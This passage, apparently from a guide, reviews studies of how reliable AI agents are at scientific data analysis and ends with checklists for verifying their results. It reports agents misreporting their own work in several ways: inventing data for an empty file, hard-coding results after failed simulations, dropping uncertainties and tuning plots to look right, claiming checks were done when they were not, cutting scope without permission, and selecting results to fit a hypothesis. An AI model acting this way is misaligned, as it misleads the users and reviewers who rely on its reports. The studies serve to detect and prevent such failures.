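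A common measure of significance is the number of signal collisions divided by the square root of the number of background collisions. Here it starts at 772/√121,352, or 2.2. An agent can raise it by giving every collision a score for how unusual it looks and keeping only those with high scores. The improvement is

SIC = ε_S / √ε_B

where ε_S and ε_B are the fractions of signal and background that remain. Keeping half the signal and 1% of the background, for example, makes the significance five times as large.

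| Model | Successful runs | Average best improvement | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 16 | 1.3 times | $0.87 |
| o4-mini | 14 of 16 | 1.8 times | $0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 of 16 | 3.4 times | $0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 16 of 16 | 4.5 times | $1.21 |

GPT-5's average improvement would raise the significance from 2.2 to about 10, and its best runs reached improvements of around 15, comparable to the best human results. But the researchers used the true labels to find the best cut-off for each run. A user with real data would not have those labels and could not tell which run was best. GPT-5 reported a signal in only nine of its 16 runs.

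One GPT-4.1 run shows that noticing a problem may not be enough to fix it. The agent that wrote the code let the classifier see which sample each collision came from, and this data leakage allowed it to separate the two samples perfectly. The agent then estimated that nearly all the collisions were signal, when the true figure was 0.6%. A second agent, which directed the work, recognised that the result was implausible but misidentified the cause, and the same mistake appeared when it repeated the analysis.

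The task was also easier than a real search, in which the analyst has to estimate the background and usually doesn't know which mass range contains the signal. The researchers gave the agents a perfect background sample and, in these runs, only the mass range that contained the signal.

### When the test is wrong

A low score can also come from a faulty test. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 250 questions, taken from four benchmarks, for which a grader had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers.

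| Cause of the rejection | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 143 | 57% |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 38% |
| Physics error by the model | 12 | 5% |

One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity. One question required an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed. After the researchers corrected or removed faulty questions and improved the grading, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on PHYBench, one of the benchmarks, rose from 26.5% to 90.2%.

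The figure of 12 in 250 is not the error rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, which still failed between 5% and 21% of its attempts on the corrected versions of six benchmarks. For two of the four benchmarks in the review, the researchers selected only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, out of up to five. This favours broken questions over ones it sometimes gets right. The figure also depends on judgement. Two reviewers examined 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, including 22 where they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. A third reviewer settled each dispute.

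SciCode, a well-known benchmark for research code, has similar flaws. Hu and colleagues examined 64 of its problems and found 192 defects that caused it to reject correct solutions. Correcting the benchmark raised the share of problems that models solved completely from 9–27% to 69–92%. The most common scientific defect was an unstated convention, such as a choice of sign, that the reference solution relied on.

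Whether the objection applies to a published data analysis depends on the type of fault. Graders are less likely to reject an equivalent answer when they compare numbers within a tolerance. Wrong reference values are also less likely in PRBench and ReplicationBench. Experts reproduced the PRBench results first, and for ReplicationBench, authors supplied their code and set the tolerances. But missing information is probably a bigger problem than in short questions. A paper can't list every choice its authors made, and the public simulation software in Collider-Bench only approximates what CMS uses.

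An agent that misses a Collider-Bench total by 20% may have done nothing wrong, since even a supervised agent was off by as much as 33%. Missing details are much less likely to explain a total that is twelve times too large. Nobody seems to have reviewed PRBench or Collider-Bench as thoroughly as the Yale team reviewed the short questions, so fair scores might be somewhat higher than the published ones.

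A published error bar is often too loose a tolerance when the agent analyses the same data as the original paper, as the overlap in the J/ψ comparison showed. An agent whose result differs from the published value by a full error bar may well have done something differently, even though the pull looks acceptable.

Ansari and colleagues caution that high scores on short questions do not imply that a model can carry out a whole research project. They gave agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none of them. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining mistakes on short questions also resemble those in longer analyses. On one question, it correctly found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it added their reciprocals instead of the numbers.

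## Repeating the same analysis

Collider-Bench's agents often gave different predictions when they repeated a task, and analyses of real data also vary. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) tested one realistic data-analysis task with 48 combinations of model, prompt and temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, and ran each combination ten times. Identical settings sometimes gave substantively different estimates, and even at a temperature of zero some runs led to different conclusions.

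The error bar from a single run describes how much the result would change if someone collected new data and analysed them in the same way. It doesn't include how much the result would change if another competent analyst took the same data but dropped different outliers, controlled for different variables or fitted a different curve.

One way to measure this second kind of spread is to give many independent runs the same data and question, and calculate the standard deviation s of their estimates. If ū is the typical uncertainty that the runs report, the total uncertainty on any one of the estimates is roughly

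u² = ū² + s²

Suppose ten agents analyse the student's resistor, each reports ± 0.6 ohms, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 ohms. Added in quadrature, these give a total uncertainty of 0.72 ohms. Averaging the ten estimates reduces the 0.4 to 0.13 but leaves the 0.6 unchanged, because all ten agents used the same readings. Treating the runs as ten separate experiments would give about ± 0.2 ohms, which is far too small.

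Another way is to list the defensible options for each choice and run every combination, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. Five choices with three options each make 243 analyses. The physicists who measured thrust changed one assumption at a time, which can miss changes that matter only in combination.

Human experts disagree too. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players of color. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. In a later study of attitudes to immigration, the analysis choices the organisers identified left 95.2% of the variation between results unexplained.

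### Five thousand runs on three questions

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* repeated this kind of study with agents. Four models ran 4,946 analyses of three hypotheses: that referees favour light-skinned players, that AI assistance slows programmers down, and that people who watch more TV news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. The task specified exactly which quantity to estimate and left every other choice to the agent.

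An auditing agent read the full record of each run and accepted 3,303 (67%). It rejected runs for faults such as invented results, estimating the wrong quantity or omitting the uncertainty. The accepted runs still disagreed. On the TV question, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as how many variables to control for and whether to pool the survey years.

The researchers also varied what they told the agents about the hypothesis.

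| Instruction | Runs rejected, all models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder 480B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect it to be false | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Neutral | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| Expect it to be true | 22% | 3% | 31% |
| Search for supporting analyses | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Find support by any means | 57% | 48% | 84% |

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most insistent instruction than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the TV question and 66 on the programming question. Removing the rejected runs narrowed these gaps but didn't close them. Telling an agent what to expect had only a modest effect. Different models given the same instruction often reached different conclusions on the soccer and programming questions.

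The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also had the lowest overall rejection rate as an analyst, at 18%. That rate may be low partly because the auditor and the analyst shared the same standards for sound work. All four models are much less capable than current ones.

The researchers also gave agents the written method of one human team from the soccer study, and the new estimates clustered around that team's result. A detailed method can therefore remove much of the spread, although the answer may still depend on the choices the method specifies.

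### When the spread is really two answers

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 agents (100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6) estimated six yearly trends from data on ten years of trades in a fund that tracks the US stock market. The interquartile range in the table is the width of the middle half of the estimates.

| Trend in | Median (% per year) | Interquartile range | Most influential choice | Variance it explains |
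|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or original values | 88% |
| Realised spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or original values | 21% |
| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% |

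These ranges were between 0.6 and 15 times the standard error that a typical agent reported. For volume, every agent found a statistically significant trend, but agents that counted dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose, so fewer shares could cost more money. It would be a mistake to add this spread to the error bar or to average the two trends. The user has to decide which kind of volume they mean. Once they have, the interquartile range falls to 0.25 or less.

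Peer review did little to narrow the spread of the agents' estimates. Each agent revised its report after receiving written comments from two reviewing agents. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the interquartile range changed by less than 11% on every question. The agents then read the five top-rated reports, and the spread among those using the same kind of measure fell by 80–99%. Much of this convergence was imitation. On the trading volume question, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

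The researchers then built a system that looks for the influential choices directly. One agent lists the analysis options for a published study, another rejects the invalid ones, and a third runs the remaining combinations. They applied it to ten published papers at a median cost of $56 per paper. For one paper, all 216 combinations gave an effect in the published direction, though it was typically about half as large. For another, 78% of the combinations gave an effect in the opposite direction. When a model from a second company repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers, so the range of analyses the system finds also depends on the model used.

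### Steady estimates and changeable verdicts

Agents can agree on the numbers but interpret them differently. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used the immigration data that 73 human teams had already analysed to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each did the analysis 20 times.

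Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run and Codex fitted 18, while a sample of 20 human teams fitted 16 per team. The estimates were broadly similar. In all three groups, most confidence intervals included zero, and both agents' average effect was −0.008 standard deviations. The agents varied some choices less than people did. For example, half of the Claude Code runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier published paper, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

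The researchers then changed the prompt. In one version they gave the agent a belief that immigration strongly reduces support, and in another they told it to select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

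The changes under the stated belief are small enough to be due to chance, but the jump from 2 to 18 is too large for that. Even so, the share of Claude Code's estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, so a user who compared only the estimates would have thought the prompt made little difference.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to missing decision rules, such as claiming support only if four of six effects are negative and significant. Twelve of the 20 plans had no decision rule. But even if all twelve of those runs supported the hypothesis, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have done so too, so writing down a rule evidently wasn't enough to keep the verdict steady.

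### Choosing one analysis out of a hundred

Most readers see only the analysis that an agent reports, not the dozens it tried. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, recorded the whole search. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds of ten, looking at the results after each round, and then chose one model to report. The prompts gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including the one about immigration, but told all of them to be rigorous.

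If there were no real effect and the 100 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Tests of models fitted to the same data are not independent, so the true chance is lower, but an agent can still choose from many results.

On immigration, agents with opposing beliefs reported effects that differed by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for human researchers with opposing views. A gap of 0.8 points remained even when the data were shuffled to remove any real relationship. In the first round, the two groups of agents had got nearly the same results. The gap grew as they searched, and again when they chose what to report.

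This seems to contradict the finding that a stated belief hardly moved the estimates. One likely reason is that Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in each run, which hides any selection at the end. Their agents also didn't have to search through ten rounds. The models and prompts differed too, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which difference was responsible.

Reviewing the reports would not have solved the problem. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 (86%). Human experts examined 40 and, by majority, passed 31 (78%). Each reported model could be reasonable by itself, and the reviewers didn't see the other 99.

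To show how unusual a reported result is, the researchers propose an "m-value":

m = 2 × min[P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)]

Here t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones. The m-value differs from a p-value in that the analysis varies instead of the data. For the immigration question, the researchers collected 4,392 acceptable analyses for about $100. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range of 0.040, while the 95% confidence interval from a single analysis was 0.014 wide on average. Combining the two in quadrature gives a width of about 0.042, three times the average for a single analysis.

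The m-value was below 0.05 for 13.5% of the human teams' results, compared with the 5% expected from random choices. The researchers consider this consistent with selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, and these analyses could look extreme even if nobody selected them for their results.

### One run per model

Moreno and colleagues originally ran their Higgs analysis with Claude Opus 4.8, which gave a signal strength of 1.20 ± 1.13, compared with an expected value of 1. They reran it once with a Codex agent using GPT-5.5 and once with Claude Fable 5. The Codex result was also near or somewhat above 1, while the Fable 5 result was negative.

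One run of each model is not enough to conclude that Fable 5 is worse at this analysis. The difference between the two results combines any difference between the models with the ordinary variation between runs of the same model, and a single run gives no estimate of that variation. It could be large, since changing how the fit treated one background moved the result from 0.34 to 1.20 within the Opus run. If two runs of the same model differed only in that choice, the standard deviation of their results would be 0.61.

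With n runs per model and a run-to-run standard deviation s, the uncertainty in the difference between two models' averages is s√(2/n). If s is 0.61, showing a difference of 0.5 at two standard deviations takes about 12 runs of each model. At ten hours per analysis, 12 runs of each of three models would take 360 hours. Moreno and colleagues say their budget ruled out repeated runs, and they present the comparison only as a hint.

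The error bars of about 1 don't settle the matter either, because all three runs used the same collisions and so share much of their statistical fluctuation. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its agents ran each paper's analysis only once, so the researchers don't know how much the results would change with different agents.

In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed each simulated sample of market data three times, deciding each time whether returns were predictable. The three stronger models reached the same decision all three times in 70–85% of samples. Qwen3-32B did so in 45% of samples with no real effect and only 15% of those with a small one. Run-to-run variation accounted for 26–46% of the variance in the stronger models' decisions. Each agreement rate comes from just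 20 samples, so one sample changes it by 5 percentage points.

### Agreement between runs

Repeated runs are good at exposing occasional mistakes. If each run has an independent 80% chance of being right, a majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. But if the runs all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, however many runs there are.

Repeated runs often share the same mistake. For one mirror, for example, Penkov's agents agreed closely with each other but got different layer thicknesses from his. This may be partly because an agent tends to follow the same plan each time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times per model and found that the sequence of steps varied much less than details such as search terms and date formats. Varying those details won't reveal a mistake in the plan.

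Using several models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Neither study involved data analysis, where identical errors may be less common because there are more ways to be wrong.

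When 35 Codex agents repeated the original task in the finance study, 34 measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range for volume fell from 10.7 to 1.7. A user who ran only Codex would have seen close agreement and no sign that measuring volume in dollars reverses the trend. All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none calculated relative changes from one period to the next, whereas 58% of human teams did so on a similar task. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. If so, any further agents given the same prompt would probably have made the same choice.

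## Errors that the written result does not disclose

When every run makes the same mistake, repeating the analysis won't expose it, and the user has to rely on the written result alone. That result may not mention an error because the agent never noticed it, noticed it but left it out, or invented output to replace a failed calculation.

An oversight, a deliberate omission and a fabrication can all produce the same sentence in a report. Suppose an agent reports a resistance of 100.3 ± 0.3 ohms when the uncertainty should be 0.6. The agent may never have opened the voltmeter's calibration certificate. It may have written in its notes that the voltmeter's scale is uncertain by 0.5%, then left out that uncertainty because it made the error bar look too large. Or the fit may have crashed, and the agent typed a plausible resistance and error bar into the script that writes the report. The files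 and messages from the run can often show which of these happened.

| Evidence | Error not noticed | Problem noticed and left out | Invented output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's notes, messages and code comments | No mention of the problem | A description of the problem | Often a crash or a missing file shortly before |
| Source of the reported number | A real calculation | A real calculation | A typed value, an assumed formula or a random-number generator |
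| Effect of changing one voltage and rerunning the code | The result changes | The result changes | The result does not respond to the data |

"Noticed" here means only that the agent wrote the problem down. A model doesn't write down everything that affects its output, so a missing note is weaker evidence than a written one. The agent may also have calculated a number without saving it, so a number missing from the saved files isn't necessarily invented. Changing a voltage reading and checking whether the reported resistance changes is a stronger test, because any real calculation of the resistance uses the voltages.

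### Good plans and wrong code

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Keane, 2026) describes many errors that the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, apparently didn't notice. The agent analyzed data from a published study of 12 years of treatment for macular degeneration, an eye disease. The original study's code provided reference results. In nine runs the agent wrote and carried out its own analysis plan, and in nine it received a plan from the investigators. Seventeen of the 18 runs finished.

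The agent chose the right statistical methods in all nine of its own plans, but a good plan did not reliably lead to correct code. The main result was a hazard ratio, here how much faster patients reach good vision for every five extra letters they can read on an eye chart at the start. The reference value was 1.434, or 43% faster.

| Agent's own plan | What the code did | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
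| Most precise: enter vision in steps of five letters | Entered vision as categories and crashed | None from the original script |
| Most detailed: leave out the number of injections | Included the number of injections | 1.329 |
| Least specific | Selected the right group of eyes | 1.427 |

The same errors recurred in independent runs. In seven of the nine runs where it used its own plan, the agent analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 because its code used a strict inequality for an eligibility limit, which excluded cases exactly at the limit. Two of the three runs in one mode gave identical results and the third made the same errors, so comparing those three would have given a user no reason to doubt the count of 5,794.

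When the agent used the investigators' plan, it got the group size right in seven of eight completed runs, but it repeatedly included the number of injections in the formula, even though the investigators had explained in the plan why that number should be left out. In four runs the hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, which reduced the apparent benefit of better starting vision from 43% to 22–26%.

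In most runs, the text accurately reported the numbers in the program's output. Comparing the two would have caught few of these errors, because the output itself was wrong. Keane's tests of the model's memory suggest that the agent didn't notice the errors. In separate sessions, the model could retrieve the published figure of 5,978 eyes, but in its analyses it reported 5,794 without pointing out the difference.

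Even without the code, a reader should have suspected one result. The agent wrote that patients with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time, called this paradoxical and explained it confidently. An error in the code had reversed the relationship. The same run also split patients' records into 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the reference analysis. This raised its concordance, a measure of how well the model ranks patients, from 0.749 to 0.867. A reader would probably have thought the higher value meant a better model.

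After the crash in the first row of the table, the agent corrected the analysis and reran it, but its summary described the new results without mentioning the crash or the change. Fixing a crash is normal, and the corrected result may be better, but anyone who ran the original script to check the summary would not have got the reported numbers.

A clinician rated eight of the 17 written summaries as satisfactory on interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the published findings. Seven had minor issues and two had serious ones. These ratings are weak evidence about the code. The run whose plan excluded injections but whose code included them received praise for a sophisticated method, although its summary didn't mention that the result differed from the published one.

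The study used one dataset and one language model, which newer models have surpassed. Later checks showed that the reference analysis violated an assumption of its statistical model. One agent mentioned this assumption, but none tested it in the original runs. Agents ran diagnostic checks in 17 of 18 runs when told to, so they were able to run them but didn't do so unprompted.

### Problems noticed and left out

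In a March 2026 account on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described a case of deliberate omission. He had supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical calculation of the shape of the particle spray from a collision. After three days, Claude had a professional-looking 20-page draft whose plots matched expectations.

Schwartz found the first problems by reading the draft closely. A term containing ln(3) seemed wrong, and when he questioned it, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". He then found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of finding the errors that made them differ.

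Claude's errors in the uncertainty band were worse. Schwartz had asked for hard, jet and soft variations, each of which shows how much the prediction depends on one part of the calculation. Claude dropped the hard variations because it thought they were too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

An analyst who leaves out the largest variation because of its size can make the uncertainty band much narrower. In an invented example with three variations of 6%, 3% and 2%, combining them in quadrature gives 7.0%, but leaving out the first gives 3.6%.

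By that stage, Claude no longer found any mistakes when asked to look for them. Schwartz describes the plots as "too good" and says he realised he would have to check every step himself. When he did, he found a more serious error in the formula that the whole paper depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it, and Schwartz needed hours to confirm that this was the problem. The final, correct plot looks similar to the faked one, so the plot alone could not have shown whether the analysis was right.

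This is one expert's account of an older model and gives no error rate, but it shows that two kinds of undisclosed error can occur in one figure. Dropping the hard variations left a known uncertainty out of the result, and altering the curve replaced part of a calculation with something that only looked right.

An agent can also present a problem in the data as a discovery. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) tested Kimi 2.5 Pro on measurements of how fast a flame burns at different pressures. The speed should fall steadily as pressure rises, but the data contained a jump from about 19.5 to 32.5 centimetres per second. Kimi noted the jump, split the data there, and fitted one part with an R² of 0.9991. Its report described two combustion regimes and gave four physical explanations, without considering measurement error.

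*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this behaviour. Eight combinations of model and software each attempted 100 research tasks based on published papers, and the agents reviewed their own work before submitting it. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a critical flaw during this review but reported the same conclusion anyway. For example, an agent forecasting demand for heating and cooling recognised that its baseline was broken. A one-line change would have fixed the baseline, but the agent left it as it was and opened its abstract with a claim that depended on it.

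The 82.5% figure may include cases where the agent described the flaw in one section and ignored it in the headline, so it does not measure how often flaws were concealed. A user who read the limitations in such a report would at least be warned, as in the MIT collider analyses. But Fei and colleagues also found reports that exaggerated success and hid negative results in 78.1% of runs. An AI judge made these classifications. It agreed well with human experts overall, but the researchers are less confident in the category that includes the 82.5%.

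### Invented output

Qiu and colleagues found invented output in several of PRBench's physics reproductions. The agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. It then filled the required data files using a simplified formula, typed-in values or a hand-adjusted curve, instead of finding the cause of the failure.

One condensed-matter task required a method called DMRG, which calculates the properties of a chain of interacting quantum particles. It builds up the chain in a warm-up stage, then sweeps back and forth along it to improve the solution. The agent's code had functions for both stages, but the sweeps only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that made the figures didn't use the simulation. They drew exponential curves with decay constants written into the code, and the values in several important figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

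The instructions had forbidden hard-coded results. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose track of such rules during long runs, which they call instruction drift, and fall back on shortcuts that satisfy the required file format. This would explain why an agent that begins with a real simulation ends with a fake one. A preference for delivering something over reporting a failure would also explain it, and Qiu and colleagues did not test which explanation is better.

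#### Data files with no data

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of instructions directly. In one task, the data file from machine sensors contained nine column headings and no readings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave an average vibration and temperature, named four machines that weren't in the file, and issued a maintenance schedule for them.

Seven models each received three tasks with empty or badly insufficient data, and each combination was run three times. One version of the prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, while the other left out these prohibitions.

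| Outcome | Reporting failure forbidden | Prohibitions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with synthetic data | 36 of 63 runs (57.1%) | 35 of 63 runs (55.6%) |
| Did not disclose the synthetic data | 13 of 63 runs (20.6%) | 2 of 63 runs (3.2%) |

Because the files were equally empty under both prompts, the models could probably detect the missing data in most of the cases that disappeared, and the prompt affected whether they reported it. An instruction never to report failure leaves an agent no permitted way to report truthfully that a file is empty. Users can avoid causing this kind of concealment by leaving that instruction out.

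It is less clear whether the prompt changed how often models made up data. Yang and colleagues conclude that it hardly did, which is right if the first row of the table includes the undisclosed cases. If the two rows are separate, the total fell from 49 runs to 37. There is some reason to suspect that they are separate, because the first-round counts, 12 and 5, add up to 17 of 21, which matches the overall problem rate the paper gives for these tasks. Either way, models made up data in more than half the runs even when they were free to report failure.

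Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to training that rewards finishing a task and to language models' tendency to fill gaps with plausible content. That may be right, but they varied only the prompt, so they didn't test either cause. The prompts also differed in several instructions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which instruction mattered.

The 63 runs are weaker evidence than 63 independent tasks would be, because models usually made the same decision each time they repeated a task. In the first round, there were five undisclosed cases out of 21 with the prohibitions and one without them, and a difference that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The later rounds had four cases with the prohibitions and one without, then four and none. These results make chance a less likely explanation, but not by as much as results from new tasks would. The models tested, which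 also included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the strongest.

#### Faults that look like data

Some invented results seem to begin with an error that the agent didn't notice. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents whose tools sometimes returned incomplete or misleading data and sometimes refused access. Agents fabricated more often when the data was incomplete than when access was refused, and most of those that fabricated had never repeated the faulty request. Agents that repeated it three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of cases and reported failure in 82.2%.

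The agents that repeated the request were probably more honest because they had recognised the fault, not because they tried again. After a refusal that was clearly not data, such as "permission denied", agents fabricated results 11–15% of the time, however often they retried. An agent is therefore most likely to invent results when a file looks usable but is missing part of its contents.

Stronger models invent results less often. Fei and colleagues found invented metrics or tables in 3 of 100 runs for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. But claims that the run's own files didn't support were about equally common in all eight systems.

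### The audit of 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for all these problems in complete research papers. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, asked scientists to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in subjects such as plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents attempted each follow-up and submitted a paper with its code and logs. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked whether each paper honestly described the work.

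Of the 135 papers, 114 failed at least one integrity check. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work that it hadn't. Some papers had more than one of these faults. Only two papers presented hard-coded results as computed.

| Model | Integrity checks passed | Papers that passed every check |
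|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 of 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 of 15 |

A paper failed if it failed any one of about 18 checks. An agent that passed each check independently 90% of the time would produce a clean paper only 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸). The percentage of checks passed is therefore a better guide to how many problems a typical paper had than the percentage of papers that passed. GPT-6 Astra passed a far higher percentage of checks than models released only months earlier.

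GPT-6 Astra also graded its own papers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same rules. Claude passed twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra had, so the figure of 114 depends heavily on the judge. But Claude ranked the three groups of models (OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight) in the same order, so GPT-6 Astra's lead is less likely to have come only from favouring its own work.

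Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand, comparing each with the agent's files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. In one paper, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting, not the result described in the text. Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor check, because it would have accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers.

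Most of these numbers appear in the files and were not invented, but the files don't show whether the agent noticed the mismatch. An agent that reads the wrong line of a table leaves the same files as one that deliberately picks a better run. The direction of the errors would be a clue, since accidental mix-ups should make a result look worse about as often as better, while deliberate choices should nearly always make it look better.

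Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 runs to see how the agents had checked their work. In 58, the agent had accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that used the same incomplete schedule to check for missing experiments. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on that report in its later reviews.

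In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognised that it hadn't met a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of continuing. In 21 runs, it reduced the scope of the work without permission. These changes are less serious when the agent discloses them, because a reader can then decide whether the smaller study is enough.

The audit also gives a rough test of Qiu and colleagues' idea of instruction drift. If agents lose track of rules as they work, an agent's longer runs should have more integrity failures than its shorter ones. Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent and found almost no relationship between running time and integrity failures (rank correlation −0.02, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.18). This counts against a strong effect of running time, although running time is a crude measure of how far an agent has moved from its instructions.

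### Stated confidence and accuracy

Agents often end a report by saying that they have verified the result. This is useful only if they say it less often when the result is wrong. Suppose 80% of an agent's results are correct, and it writes "verified" on 95% of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones. The chance that a verified result is correct is then

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.81

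so the word has raised it by only one percentage point. If the agent wrote "verified" on just 20% of its wrong results, the chance would be 95%.

No study covered here measures those two rates, but several suggest that current agents are closer to the first case. Schwartz found that Claude said "verified" when it hadn't checked, and that it tended to stop looking after finding one error. Lee and colleagues saw lenient checking in nine runs out of ten. Some agents in the study by Frochte and Schmidt described a poor fit as close to the noise. Four reports in that study gave the numbers without judging them, which at least lets the reader judge them.

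Citing a source for a statement makes it easier to check, but the statement can still be wrong. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes the results of Kosmos, an AI research system that links every statement in its reports to a paper or to its own analysis. Independent scientists examined 102 of those statements and judged 79.4% accurate.

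Confidence expressed as a number is easier to test, because 95% intervals should contain the true value about 95% of the time. By this test, Claude Fable 5.2 was reliable in the heat-flow experiments, but Claude Opus 5.5 at its default setting was not. The same interval can therefore be trustworthy from one model and far too narrow from another. The only way to tell is to compare many of a model's intervals with known answers on similar problems.

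## Checking an analysis before accepting it

Someone checking a single analysis can also run the agent's code on simulated data and compare its intervals with the known answers. This is the best test of an error bar, but it takes some preparation, and quicker checks will catch many errors first.

### The order of checks

| Check | How to do it | Errors it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Units and orders of magnitude | Estimate the result and its error bar by hand | A wrong unit, a missing factor, a variance reported as a standard uncertainty |
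| Propagation formula | Recalculate the uncertainty by Monte Carlo | Wrong derivatives, uncertainties added directly, omitted covariances, strong curvature |
| Weights and error scaling | Double the input error bars and refit | Inverted weights, unwanted rescaling |
| Residuals | Plot them in order, divided by their error bars | A wrong model, a bad point, error bars of the wrong size |
| Independent fit | Fit the raw data again with other software and starting values | A false minimum, a parameter stuck at its bound, a coding error |
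| Known values | Compare with published or reference results | Calibration and normalisation errors |
| Trace | Follow each reported number back to its code and data | Invented, outdated or misattributed numbers |

The quickest checks come first. The comparison with known values comes late because people tend to stop looking for mistakes once a result agrees with what they expected. Tracing every number by hand takes longest, but a reviewer who suspects that the agent invented a number should start there.

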